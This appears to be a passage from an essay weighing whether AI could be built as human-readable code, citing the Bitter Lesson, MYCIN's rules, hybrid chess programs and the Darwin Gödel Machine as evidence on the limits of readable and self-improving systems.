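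The main historical evidence against readable AI is what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the Bitter Lesson: general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to write down human thinking. MYCIN's rules, for example, left out whatever doctors couldn't put into words. A language model could write millions of rules, but much of what it knows may be equally hard to write down. People might also be able to read each line of the result without understanding the whole. Reading 100 million lines at one line a second would take a person more than three years without a break. An AI could read them much faster, but it would still have to understand how they work together.

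A hybrid would avoid some of this by leaving the difficult judgements to a neural network, as chess programs do when they combine a hand-written search with a network that evaluates positions. But the network would still need training, and the readable part would be much like the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote, where the underlying model limited the gains. A hybrid would meet the conditions of seed AI only if its readable part could do good AI research without relying on an opaque model for ideas, and there is no evidence yet that any program can do this.
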